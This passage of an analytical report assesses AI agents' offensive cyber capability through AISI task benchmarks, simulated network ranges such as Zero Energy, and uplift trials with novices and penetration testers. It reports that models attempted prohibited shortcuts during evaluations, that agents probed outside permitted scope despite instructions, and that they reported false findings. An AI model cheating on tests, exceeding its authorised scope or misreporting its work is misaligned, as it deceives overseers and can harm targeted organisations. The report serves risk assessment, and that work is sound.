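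Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either of AISI's trends predicted. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks estimated to take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. AISI could not tell whether these two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

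### When the tasks run out

These results also showed that AISI's tasks were too short to measure Mythos Preview's horizon precisely. The longest takes an expert about 12 hours. To find a model's horizon, evaluators need tasks long enough for it to fail, and Mythos Preview failed hardly any of the longest ones. A model that could manage two days of expert work might get the same results as one that could manage two months. The curve still gives an estimate of the horizon, but the upper limit of its margin of error becomes very large.

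AISI capped each task at 2.5 million tokens because success rates without that limit were too high for it to calculate a horizon. The cap makes old and new models easier to compare, but it understates what the new ones can do for an operator willing to pay for more tokens.

Adding harder tasks would help, but grading them requires finding experts who can spend a day or more on each one, and one expert may take twice as long as another. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, with few human timings for them, so one unusual task or unusually quick expert could noticeably change the estimate.

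AISI's two lower levels also no longer do much to distinguish the best models. Mythos Preview was in the top group on both, with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. Sperisen and colleagues found that their harder capture-the-flag tasks were very difficult for people who had eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025, but they report that users with no cyber expertise can now solve all of them. High scores on such tasks used to be a warning of what might come, but are now closer to the least expected of a leading model.

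AISI has turned to harder tests. Its latest results, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), come from a simulated network rather than single tasks, so it is hard to extend the record of results by skill level to the newest models. These models probably do at least as well as Mythos Preview on the expert tasks, but an extra ten or twenty points on eight tasks would be weak evidence of how much better they are.

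### Token budgets and harnesses

A score also depends on how long the evaluators let the model work. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests with budgets of up to 50 million tokens. About 8% of the tasks became solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. For example, AISI says a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million.

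Token limits can affect time horizons even more. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% time horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. At the firm's rate of one doubling every 5.7 months, an increase that large would normally take about ten months. Two studies of the same model could therefore get results that differ by most of a year's progress only because one allowed more tokens.

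Comparisons between models seem to depend less on the token budget than individual scores do. AISI matched recent open-weight models with older commercial ones that performed similarly, using 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The matches stayed the same when it repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens and all 96 tasks.

Buying more tokens takes no skill and little money. AISI's runs with the 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average and never more than $60. A novice who can afford a few failed attempts can benefit from the extra tokens as easily as an expert.

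Improving a harness takes more knowledge. AISI's specialists spent two weeks refining the instructions, tools and structure around one leading model, and raised its success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. Their best harness reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. An operator who can't do this work would have to download a good harness or pay for the extra tokens. Evaluators also have to avoid giving models credit for cheating. Every model in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* sometimes attempted prohibited shortcuts, such as searching the internet for solutions, so AISI checks the records by hand before publishing scores.

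### Whether human experience is the right scale

Grading tasks by years of experience relies on the assumption, only partly true, that what is hard for people is also hard for a model. AISI itself says that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard.

With 2.5 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, but only about 85% of the apprentice tasks. The newer version of the model may account for some of the difference, and a few apprentice tasks could be faulty, but the model apparently failed at some things that a person learns in a year or two.

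People need ten years to become experts partly because reading takes time and they seldom encounter unusual flaws. A model's training data covers far more programming languages, protocols and old vulnerabilities than any one person could read about, so a task that is hard mainly because few people know the subject may be easy for a model. Models can also struggle with skills that most people practise in their first year. In late 2025, Irregular found that models wrote correct commands and suggested sensible next steps, but often couldn't work out what to try when something blocked them in a realistic network.

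The human skill levels seem to put tasks in roughly the right order of difficulty for AI, on average. Models managed apprentice tasks before expert ones, and Mythos Preview's scores fell from 95% to 85% to 73% between the lowest level and the highest, even with a bigger budget at the highest. The levels are much less reliable as a measure of how much harder one level is than another for AI. A person takes most of a decade to go from apprentice to expert, while AI went from 50% on apprentice tasks to about 70% on expert ones in roughly half a year.

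Evaluators could instead grade each task by how many models fail it. Those grades would better predict the next model's results, but they wouldn't measure how much human skill the model replaces. Years of experience are a more useful scale for judging what an operator no longer needs to know, even if a model can complete some of the expert tasks easily.

The mismatch makes a model's failures hard to predict. If an agent has just written an exploit that would have taken an expert a day, a novice has no reason to expect it to get stuck on something an apprentice could do. Someone with a year of experience could recognise the problem and help the agent past it, but the novice might have to give up.

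## Tests on simulated networks

An agent that gets stuck on an apprentice-level problem may never reach the expert-level ones it could have solved, because most steps in an intrusion depend on earlier steps. Capture-the-flag scores don't show how often this happens, because in those tasks the agent starts with one target and knows that it contains something to find. On a cyber range, the agent has to decide what to attack, apply what it learned on one machine to the next, and recover from its own mistakes.

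Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 single challenges at least once. On scenarios that require a complete attack, its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's two results aren't strictly comparable, because solving a challenge once is easier than solving it every time, and some of the single challenges test skills other than attacking networks. But even a model that is very good at each part of an attack would probably score lower on complete attacks.

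### The arithmetic of chained steps

Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the agent must get every one right. If its chance of success at each step is p, and success at one step doesn't affect the next, its chance of completing the attack is p^32. An agent that succeeds at 95% of steps will complete about 19% of its attacks, and one that succeeds at 99% will complete about 72%. A gain of four percentage points at each step makes the whole attack almost four times as likely to succeed, so measuring the steps separately can make an improvement look smaller than it is.

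Real agents can retry or look for another way, which greatly changes the result. The figures below assume each try has a 95% chance of success.

| What the agent can do | Chance of at least one complete attack |
|---|---|
| Try each step once | 19% |
| Follow two entirely separate routes of 32 steps | 35% |
| Start the whole attack again, up to ten attempts | 88% |
| Try each step a second time if the first try fails | 92% |

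A second try reduces the chance of failing at a step from 5% to 0.25%. It adds little to the cost of an attempt, because the agent needs it at only one step in 20. Ten complete attempts could cost ten times as much as one. An alternative route around each obstacle helps as much as a second try. A separate route for the whole attack helps much less, because it has another 32 steps at which the agent could fail.

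These figures are calculated as if failures were random. But an agent that fails because it doesn't understand something will probably fail again for the same reason. If each step carries a 4% chance of a problem the agent can't solve, it will complete only about 27% of its attacks, even with unlimited retries. To do better, it needs a way around the problem, a more capable model or a person who can explain what is wrong. A skilled operator is therefore most useful for failures that retrying can't fix.

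### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32 steps of The Last Ones. Its earlier paper on the range, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, gave an estimate of 14 hours. In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

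A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10, according to AISI. If every step were equally hard, completing 3 of 10 attempts would take about 96.3% reliability per step, and completing 6 of 10 would take about 98.4%. A small improvement in reliability could therefore have doubled the number of completed attacks. Chance could also explain the difference, because a model that completed 45% of its attempts in the long run would complete three or fewer out of ten about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often.

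However, some steps were harder than others. The best run by any model released up to February 2026 completed 22 of the 32 steps. By the research paper's estimate, those 22 would take an expert only about 6 of the 14 hours, so more than half of the work was in the last ten. An average of 16 steps therefore represents much less than half of the expert labour in the full intrusion.

Results from a range called Cooling Tower are better evidence that the newer Mythos Preview had improved. The range simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery. This attack has only seven steps, but they are much harder. The most recent models in the research paper averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps and never got past the third. The first version of Mythos Preview did not complete the range either. AISI explained that it got stuck in the sections with ordinary office technology, so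 its failure was little evidence of whether it could attack machinery. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

The newer model evidently knew enough about both machinery and computers to complete a small simulation of physical sabotage, though an attack like Stuxnet would be much harder.

Both ranges start with the intruder already inside the network, and nobody defends them. AISI concluded from the first results that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access, but was unsure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

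### Buying tokens instead of expertise

In its research paper, AISI also measured how much agents gain from a larger token budget. Across seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. According to the paper, this required "no specific technical sophistication from the operator".

The 59% appears to be a relative increase in the number of steps completed. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps on The Last Ones with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million, a similar gain. The figure does not mean that 59% more attacks succeeded, since no model in the comparison completed the range.

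With more tokens, an agent can read more of what it finds, try ideas that probably won't work and recover from dead ends. An expert watching could tell the agent at once that some of those ideas were hopeless, so the operator can replace some expert judgement by paying for more searching. This works only while the agent still has useful things to try, and AISI found that the gains did not level off at budgets of up to 100 million tokens.

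But each additional step took more tokens than the last. As on AISI's single tasks, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of steps, a little under two for Opus 4.6. If this pattern had continued, Opus 4.6 would have needed several hundred times the 100-million-token budget to average all 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed the range in three attempts within 100 million tokens.

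A better model therefore helps far more than a larger token budget, at least on this range. With the budget fixed at 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 in 18 months. Choosing the newer model took no more hacking skill than raising the token limit, so any operator with access to the models and a suitable harness could get both gains.

An agent that has misunderstood the network can also waste extra tokens. A novice can't easily tell it from one that is making slow progress, and may pay for another 50 million tokens while the agent repeats the same mistake.

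### Zero Energy

The Last Ones contained a sequence of vulnerabilities that its designers had arranged to lead to the goal, so an agent that kept looking was bound to be near something useful. On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security controls. Its designers had planted no route, so an agent could get through only by discovering a weakness they had not put there.

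Zero Energy is a cyber range that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The work took five months, and AISI expected the range to remain difficult for much longer than it did. Two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run the first time AISI used it.

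| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 | None |
| Median time to succeed | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost of success | $168 | $429 | – |

A fault in the testing equipment cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, but it might not always succeed, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would get the same result about one time in 20. Even 78% would be far better than Mythos Preview's first results on the easier range.

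News reports focused on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took about three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also corrects a popular comparison of the model's five hours with the five months that people spent on the range. People spent those months building and securing the network, not breaking into it.

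AISI found that the two Astra models treated the network as a research problem. They formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. This kind of planning used to be the part of an operation that most clearly needed an expert, but the Astra models did it from a high-level goal without human help. OpenAI considers it one sign of "Critical" cyber capability if a model can devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets from such a goal. AISI says the results support OpenAI's decision to put both models in that category.

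Thesis9 reports that AISI cautioned that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, so a skilled operator could have turned its failure into success. The Astra models already succeeded every time, so an expert could only have made their attacks faster, cheaper or quieter. Because they always passed, the test can't show how much an expert would help them on a harder network.

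AISI misconfigured the range, giving the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. They had no login credentials, but they were effectively in the position of an intruder who already had a foothold. The runs are therefore strong evidence that the models could take over a hardened network from inside, but much weaker evidence that they could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

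How much this head start helped is unclear. An attacker can often get a foothold with a leaked password, which takes little skill, but a company that follows good security practice should be harder to enter that way. But real networks also contain configuration mistakes. Zero Energy had one that mattered, even though specialists spent five months on the network and experts reviewed its design.

### AgentCyberRange

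AISI has so far tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a public collection of ranges that allows comparisons between companies' models and tests that outsiders can repeat. The team, at Fudan University, built the collection and tested six combinations of model and harness on it, with the same prompts and limits for each.

One part of the benchmark tests whether an agent can break into 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities, including zero-days, known vulnerabilities and some that the researchers added. In the hardest setting, the agent receives only the address of the application. It has to find pages that no link leads to, work out what input they accept and exploit them. The other part tests what the agent can do after a break-in, on eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. The agent receives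 the address of an entry point and has to move deeper into the network. Some services have no vulnerabilities, so the agent can't assume that every service it finds can be exploited. Separate software checks each success the agent claims.

GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding agent Codex performed best, succeeding on 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. When Liu and colleagues gave it more concrete hints, the scores rose to 33.0% and 46.3%. The hints available in the benchmark include which pages are vulnerable and to what kind of attack, or a map of the network and its known vulnerabilities.

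These hints roughly approximate the help of a skilled operator who has studied the target and tells the agent where to look. By that measure, expertise doubled the agent's success at getting in and raised its success inside the network by almost half. This probably exaggerates what a real expert would add, because real intruders don't get a reliable list of the vulnerable pages. Even with hints, the agent failed at about two-thirds of the web tasks.

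The gain inside the networks is not much smaller than the 59% that AISI measured from a tenfold increase in tokens. The two studies used different models and tasks, so we can't calculate from them exactly how many tokens equal one expert. But the comparison suggests that with models of early 2026, a novice with a larger token budget could make up for a good part of the help they lacked.

GPT-5.5's AgentCyberRange scores look surprisingly low given that it completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, but the two tests have different requirements. The Last Ones has a single chain of planted weaknesses, and AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens to follow it. In AgentCyberRange, an agent has to find many separate weaknesses, and it can break into several machines and still score far below the maximum. Judging by Zero Energy, the Astra models would probably do much better, so scores of 16.1% and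 31.7% probably understate what the best agents of December 2026 can do.

The agents also found real vulnerabilities that Liu and colleagues had not known about, including a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images. But they often missed hidden pages, failed at long chains of steps, and got different results in identical runs. Some of the networks also contained defences and honeypots (decoy systems meant to expose intruders). The agents got past some of the defences but triggered honeypots and left signs that would have warned a defender.

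### What the ranges leave out

Liu and colleagues' decoys are still an exception. On The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, agents could set off alarms without penalty. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team watched the network or tried to remove the intruder. AISI's results therefore don't show whether an agent could stay hidden or keep its access once somebody was looking for it.

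This omission matters most for the agents' greatest strength, persistence. Suppose each try at a step carries a 3% chance that a defender notices and shuts the intruder out. An intruder who needs one try for each of 32 steps will escape notice about 38% of the time, while one who needs three tries per step will do so only about 5% of the time. On a range without defenders, both would get the same score. An expert who knows which tries to skip may therefore be much more useful on a monitored network than on any of these ranges. An operator could tell an agent to work quietly, but the published scores don't measure how well it would do so.

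Many organisations do not monitor their networks closely. The two companies that Anthropic reached after its models broke into their systems had not noticed the intrusions. An undefended range may be fairly realistic for organisations like these. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, which should give better evidence about organisations that do monitor their networks.

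The tests also leave out the safeguards on public models. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, with the cyber safeguards off. According to Thesis9, OpenAI then launched the model with tighter limits on high-risk requests and reserved a more permissive version for approved security users. The results are therefore a better guide to what someone with unrestricted access could do than to what someone using the public version could do.

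Most of the ranges also skip the initial break-in. AgentCyberRange suggests that this may make the agents look more capable than they are, since GPT-5.5 succeeded about half as often on the web applications as inside the networks. However, the two rates are for different kinds of task, and an attacker with a stolen password would not need to exploit a web application.

Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. A real company could be harder to attack because an agent would have more to search, or easier because there would be more ways in and employees who might open a malicious file. Thesis9 quotes AISI's description of the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models could probably do more than this one network required. That is a reasonable judgement of the models' abilities, but they could still do worse against real companies,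 where someone may be watching the network.

None of these tests put a beginner in charge, either. Specialists set up the runs and decided when each one was over, whereas a person with no security training would have to work out alone whether the agent had succeeded.

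## Experiments with novices and experienced users

To find out whether a beginner could manage an agent, researchers have to give beginners AI and see what they achieve. They look for uplift, which is how much AI help improves a person's results. An agent's score when it works alone doesn't measure uplift, because uplift also depends on what the person could do without AI and how well they use it.

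Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent completes 80% of attacks by itself. An expert who already completes 75% would gain five percentage points by using it. A beginner who completes none could gain 80, but only if he can install the agent, give it a sensible task and tell when it has finished. If half of beginners fail at one or more of these steps, the average gain across all beginners is 40 points.

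### Why the comparison needs a control group

Researchers need a control group that attempts the same tasks without AI, since people with AI might do well only because the tasks are easy. They also need to assign people to the groups at random, because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't.

Mitchell (2026) reports in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* that Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, compared 120 competition teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. Experienced teams were much more productive with AI, but less skilled teams got weaker results. Agents may confuse beginners, or the beginners who chose to use AI may have been those who expected to do badly. Because teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, there is no good way to tell which.

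Randomized studies can still mismeasure how much AI helps. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, warns that people in the control group may use commercial AI at home or see AI answers in a search engine. Either would make the uplift look smaller than it is. Motivation also matters, because a volunteer may give up sooner than a criminal who expects to make a lot of money quickly. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that a developer may update the model during a study, so that later participants get different help from earlier ones.

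The first experiments had very few participants. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI*, published by the Atlantic Council, describes one from June 2023 in which four people solved hacking puzzles with either ChatGPT or a search engine. ChatGPT helped the beginners write working code faster, but they were bad at noticing when it was wrong.

### RAND's trial of the 2025 chatbots

AISI commissioned a much larger trial from RAND, which ran it from September 2025 to January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which gave half of its 157 participants access to AI and compared them with the other half. Some participants were novices, while others had technical backgrounds, including some experience of cyber security. Participants attempted three attack chains, each a complete operation made up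 of successive questions. The AI users had chatbots based on leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI.

The novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to continue. This makes sense for a chatbot, which can explain how to start a scan to someone who has never done one. Later steps are harder for it to help with because they depend on what the earlier ones revealed, and the novice has to recognise what matters and describe it. An attacker gains nothing from the first steps alone, since the valuable data is at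 the end of the chain, but onboarding could increase the number of people who persist long enough to learn the rest.

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These figures are hard to interpret because they leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some slow participants finish who would otherwise have given up, their long times would make the AI group look slower, and the true gain in speed would be larger than RAND measured.

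Half of the roughly 78 people with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those who did, about 16 people, had to follow up at least three times. The trial therefore measured the help people could get from public chatbots with their safeguards on. Someone with an unrestricted model might have gained more.

### How much 157 people can show

Most of the differences were not statistically significant, which means that chance could plausibly have produced them. The size of the groups explains why. For a difference between two completion rates, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

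1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the completion rates with and without AI, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. If the trial had two skill tiers of equal size, dividing its 157 people by tier and by access to AI would leave about 39 in each group. If about half of each group completed the chain, the margin would be about 22 points.

| | Estimated gain from AI | 95% range |
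|---|---|---|
| Novices | 18 points | −4 to 40 |
| Technical participants | 5 points | −17 to 27 |
| Difference between the two gains | 13 points | −18 to 44 |

On these assumptions, the results would be consistent with AI more than doubling the number of novices who succeed, but also with AI slightly hindering them. They would be even weaker evidence on whether novices gain more than technical people, because that comparison combines the uncertainty of all four groups. The margin of error is smaller when completion rates are far from 50%. If 10% of novices had completed the chain without AI and 28% with it, the margin would be about 17 percentage points, and the 18-point gain would barely exceed it.

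The trial was too small to show that the chatbots were useless. If AI raised novices' completion rate from 41% to 59%, a trial with 39 people in each group would miss the effect nearly two times in three. Researchers would need about 120 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter standard for new causal claims, which allows a false alarm only once in 200 trials instead of once in 20. Meeting that standard would take about 200 people in each group, or 800 in total for a trial with two tiers.

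The harder chains also produced too few successes to compare, because nearly everyone failed. Even if none of the 78 or so AI users had completed a hard chain, the true success rate for people like them could have been almost 4%. At that rate, any one would-be attacker would probably fail, but dozens out of a few thousand would succeed.

A biology trial from the summer of 2025 had a similar result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of novices with AI completed a set of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The trial had 153 participants, so these percentages represent four people and five people. AI models had been doing very well on written biology tests, and the trial is a reason not to assume that a model with high scores will make its users more capable.

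*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that statistical power matters less in a descriptive study, which aims to observe how people and AI work together, although it still prefers large groups to small ones. RAND's observation about onboarding is descriptive in this sense. It suggests where people get stuck, which a researcher could learn from 20 careful observations. But observation can't measure how large the uplift is, and some developers' rules depend on its size. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company for setting a danger threshold at "material uplift" for a moderately skilled attacker without giving a number. Without one, even a perfect trial couldn't establish whether a model had crossed the threshold.

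### From chatbots to agents

RAND's trial was soon out of date. In June 2026, a month after publishing it, RAND released a follow-up in which Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, while the human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of cyber security, and they intervened only to get past frozen processes.

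If novices could get the same results, AI would have raised their success rate on the harder chains from almost zero to nearly 100% within a few months. A trial could detect an effect that large with fewer than 800 people.

The models were newer than those in the trial and worked as agents rather than chatbots, so the operator no longer had to carry out each step. A novice using a chatbot could mistype a command or misread the result, and the chatbot had only the information the novice chose to give it.

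Sperisen and colleagues changed both the model and how people worked with it, so their results can't show how much each change contributed. To separate the two effects, RAND would have to run the older models as agents or give people Opus 4.6 in an ordinary chat window.

In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) recorded how 41 competitors used an AI assistant over 24 hours at a university hacking competition, and ran autonomous agents on the same 17 new challenges. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have placed it second, and its model usage cost $96.32. The researchers concluded that poor prompts and missing context often held the human teams back more than limits in the models' reasoning did. Experts gave the assistant more technical detail. Novices tended to repeat the same question in the hope of a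 better answer, though a few used the assistant to learn what they were missing and then solved challenges that would otherwise have been beyond them.

Tang and colleagues also tested four agent designs, each with three Claude models. All the designs did about equally badly with the weaker models, and the better ones pulled ahead only with stronger models. Probably neither a better design nor a stronger model would have been enough on its own to solve all of RAND's challenges. Someone who can't tell a strong model what it needs to know also gets less out of it.

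The competition had no control group, and its competitors could choose among many models, so the comparison between people and agents is rough. Competitors who knew little about security but had used AI a lot got competitive scores, while those with intermediate security knowledge and little experience of AI solved few challenges. These subgroups were small and the participants rated their own expertise, but the pattern is worth testing properly. If it holds, a trial that sorts people only by technical background may overlook a skill that matters more, experience with AI.

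### What the follow-up did not test

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that the harder challenges are now within reach of anyone who can install Claude Code. They inferred this from tests in which researchers ran the agents, and neither RAND study gave an agent to a novice. The inference is fairly good because the prompts contained so little expertise. The case of the novice who breached 14 companies with vague orders also suggests that some beginners can manage an agent well enough.

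Still, the researchers contributed more than their prompts. They knew that every challenge had a solution, so they had reason to keep going when an agent seemed stuck. They could also recognise a frozen process and restart the work. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that installing Claude Code may put off some non-technical users, but expect this obstacle to shrink, partly because a chatbot can explain the installation.

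The targets also had no security team to respond to attacks, and neither did AISI's ranges. Sperisen and colleagues point out that AI may be helping defenders too, which a test of attack alone doesn't measure.

At least one agent also saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on a target, so the reported times and costs may be slightly too low. This doesn't change the main result much, because the earlier model made that progress by itself. A real victim's system could also be easier for the next intruder's agent to enter if it hasn't been completely repaired.

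Refusals could still have stopped some novices, since they slowed the participants in the original trial. But refusals may not limit access to a given level of model ability for long. UK AISI found that on its single cyber tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which was released about four months earlier. Schneier expects people to share versions of such models without safeguards.

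### Experienced testers with an agent

In November 2026, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported a controlled study of what agents add for people who already know how to break into systems. The researchers recruited 40 penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission to find their weaknesses. They matched the testers in 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly chose one member of each pair to work with Claude Code running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same simulated company network, starting with only an entry address and a list of what they were allowed to test. The researchers also had the agent attack the network once by itself.

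| | 20 testers with AI | 20 testers without AI | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Obtained findings inside the internal network | 13 testers | 3 testers | No |
| Went outside the permitted area | 15 testers | 2 testers | Yes |

The score adds up points for each weakness, with more for serious ones. AI raised the share of testers who got results inside the internal network from 15% to 65%. The same formula gives a margin of error of about 26 percentage points on this 50-point gain. Yu and colleagues had only a quarter as many participants as RAND, but the effect was large enough to show clearly. The AI cost only about $7.50 per person.

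AI did not even out the testers' results. The highest score, 158, belonged to a tester working without AI, while the best score with AI was 135. Testers without AI also found 16 weaknesses that nobody with AI reported, including one critical weakness.

Yu and colleagues argue that people and AI together achieved something neither could easily do alone, since the agent by itself never reached the internal network. But a single run of the agent alone is weak evidence for this. Seven of the 20 testers with AI also failed to reach the network, so an agent that did as well alone as with a tester would still fail 35% of the time.

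The records of the testers' actions are more persuasive. They intervened 1,131 times, each about once every eight and a half minutes, most often to tell the agent what to do next. When the agent told one tester that it had run out of options, the tester told it to keep looking, and it found another way in and reached the internal network. Another tester accepted a similar report and stopped. A third saw that the agent had stalled on one web application and sent it to a different one, which led further into the network. When the agent worked alone, it spent its time on the first application and found many weaknesses there, but none that led further.

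A persistent beginner could also tell an agent to keep looking, but knowing which of two applications is more promising takes more experience. Yu and colleagues tested no novices, so their study can't show how much of the gain depended on the testers' existing knowledge. The study also doesn't show that the best agents need such help, because it used only one model on one network. On RAND's challenges, Opus 4.6 needed almost no help.

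Testers with AI made 505 attempts to go outside the permitted area, compared with 8 by those without, although four people accounted for most of them. A criminal has no permitted area, but stray probes like these would add to the risk of detection in a real attack. Some agents made them even after the tester had told them which networks to leave alone, so a careful operator can't rely on instructions to prevent them.

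The testers also had to check the agent's claims. Reviewers rejected 25.5% of the findings from testers with AI, compared with about 19% of those from testers without it. One report described taking over an account that the agent had never logged in to, and another named the wrong machine as the source of stolen credentials. Professionals let these mistakes through after working with the agent all day. A beginner would probably catch fewer mistakes, and might threaten a company over data that the agent had never taken.

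## What the range implies for assessing risk

AI more than doubled the average score of professional testers, and it helped a careless beginner breach 14 companies. Neither result shows how much harm to expect from AI-assisted intrusions, because that also depends on how many people attack, how often they try and how much damage they do when they succeed.

### Expected loss as a sum

Risk analysts combine these factors into an expected loss, which is the average loss per year if the same conditions lasted for many years. For each kind of attack they multiply four numbers, and then they add up the results:

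expected loss = sum over all kinds of attack of (capable attackers × attempts each × chance of success × damage per success)

A capable attacker is someone who wants to attack and can make a serious attempt with the tools and AI they have. This formula multiplies its components, while Anthropic's risk score for banned accounts adds them.

In the invented example below, the easy attacks use things like leaked passwords, and the hard ones use zero-days against well-protected organisations.

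| | Easy attacks | Hard attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Capable attackers | 10,000 | 50 |
| Attempts each per year | 10 | 4 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 25% |
| Successful attacks | 2,000 | 50 |
| Damage per success | $50,000 | $20 million |
| Expected loss per year | $100 million | $1 billion |

On average, an easy attacker costs victims $10,000 a year and a hard attacker costs them $20 million. Tripling the number of easy attackers would therefore add 20,000 people and $200 million in annual losses. Ten more hard attackers, an increase of only 20%, would add the same losses.

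AI can also move people from the first column to the second. If ten of the 10,000 easy attackers became as effective as the existing experts, the loss would rise by almost $200 million, even though the other 99.9% would be no more dangerous than before. In practice, the newcomers would probably do less damage than experts, since many would not know which data was valuable or how to get paid for it. But if each did a tenth as much damage, 100 of them, or 1% of the group, would have the same effect.

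A better model may raise several factors at once. For the easy attacks, doubling the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes and their success rate would multiply the loss by eight, adding $700 million. For the hard attacks, raising the same three factors by 20% would add about $728 million.

Ten attempts a year is a reasonable guess for someone who does the work personally, but far too low for someone with agents. The hacker in the Cairn campaign tried more than 1,200 websites and got into more than 100. If 100 of the people making easy attacks ran campaigns of that size, they would break into about 10,000 sites. At $50,000 each, the loss would be $500 million, five times the original total for easy attacks. The real figure might be much lower, because a break-in at a neglected product-support site probably costs its owner far less than $50,000. Still, a few heavy users of agents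 could do more damage than thousands of ordinary criminals, and an average for the whole group would not show this.

### What the sum leaves out

The formula treats every attack as separate, but attackers compete for the same victims. A second thief who copies the same customer records does little new damage, and a company that has just lost money usually improves its security. So tripling the number of attackers would probably less than triple the loss.

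Attacks can also succeed or fail together. In the example, easy attackers make 100,000 attempts a year and succeed in 2% of them. If the attempts are independent, close to 2,000 will succeed every year, and the annual loss will stay near $100 million. Now suppose that all 100,000 targets use the same program, and that each year there is a 2% chance that someone finds a flaw that lets attackers into all of them. The expected annual loss is still $100 million, but about one year in 50 has a $5 billion loss and the other years have none. Insurers and repair crews could handle steady losses much more easily than a sudden $5 billion loss. AI may make such sudden losses more common, because many attackers using the same model could find the same flaw at about the same time.

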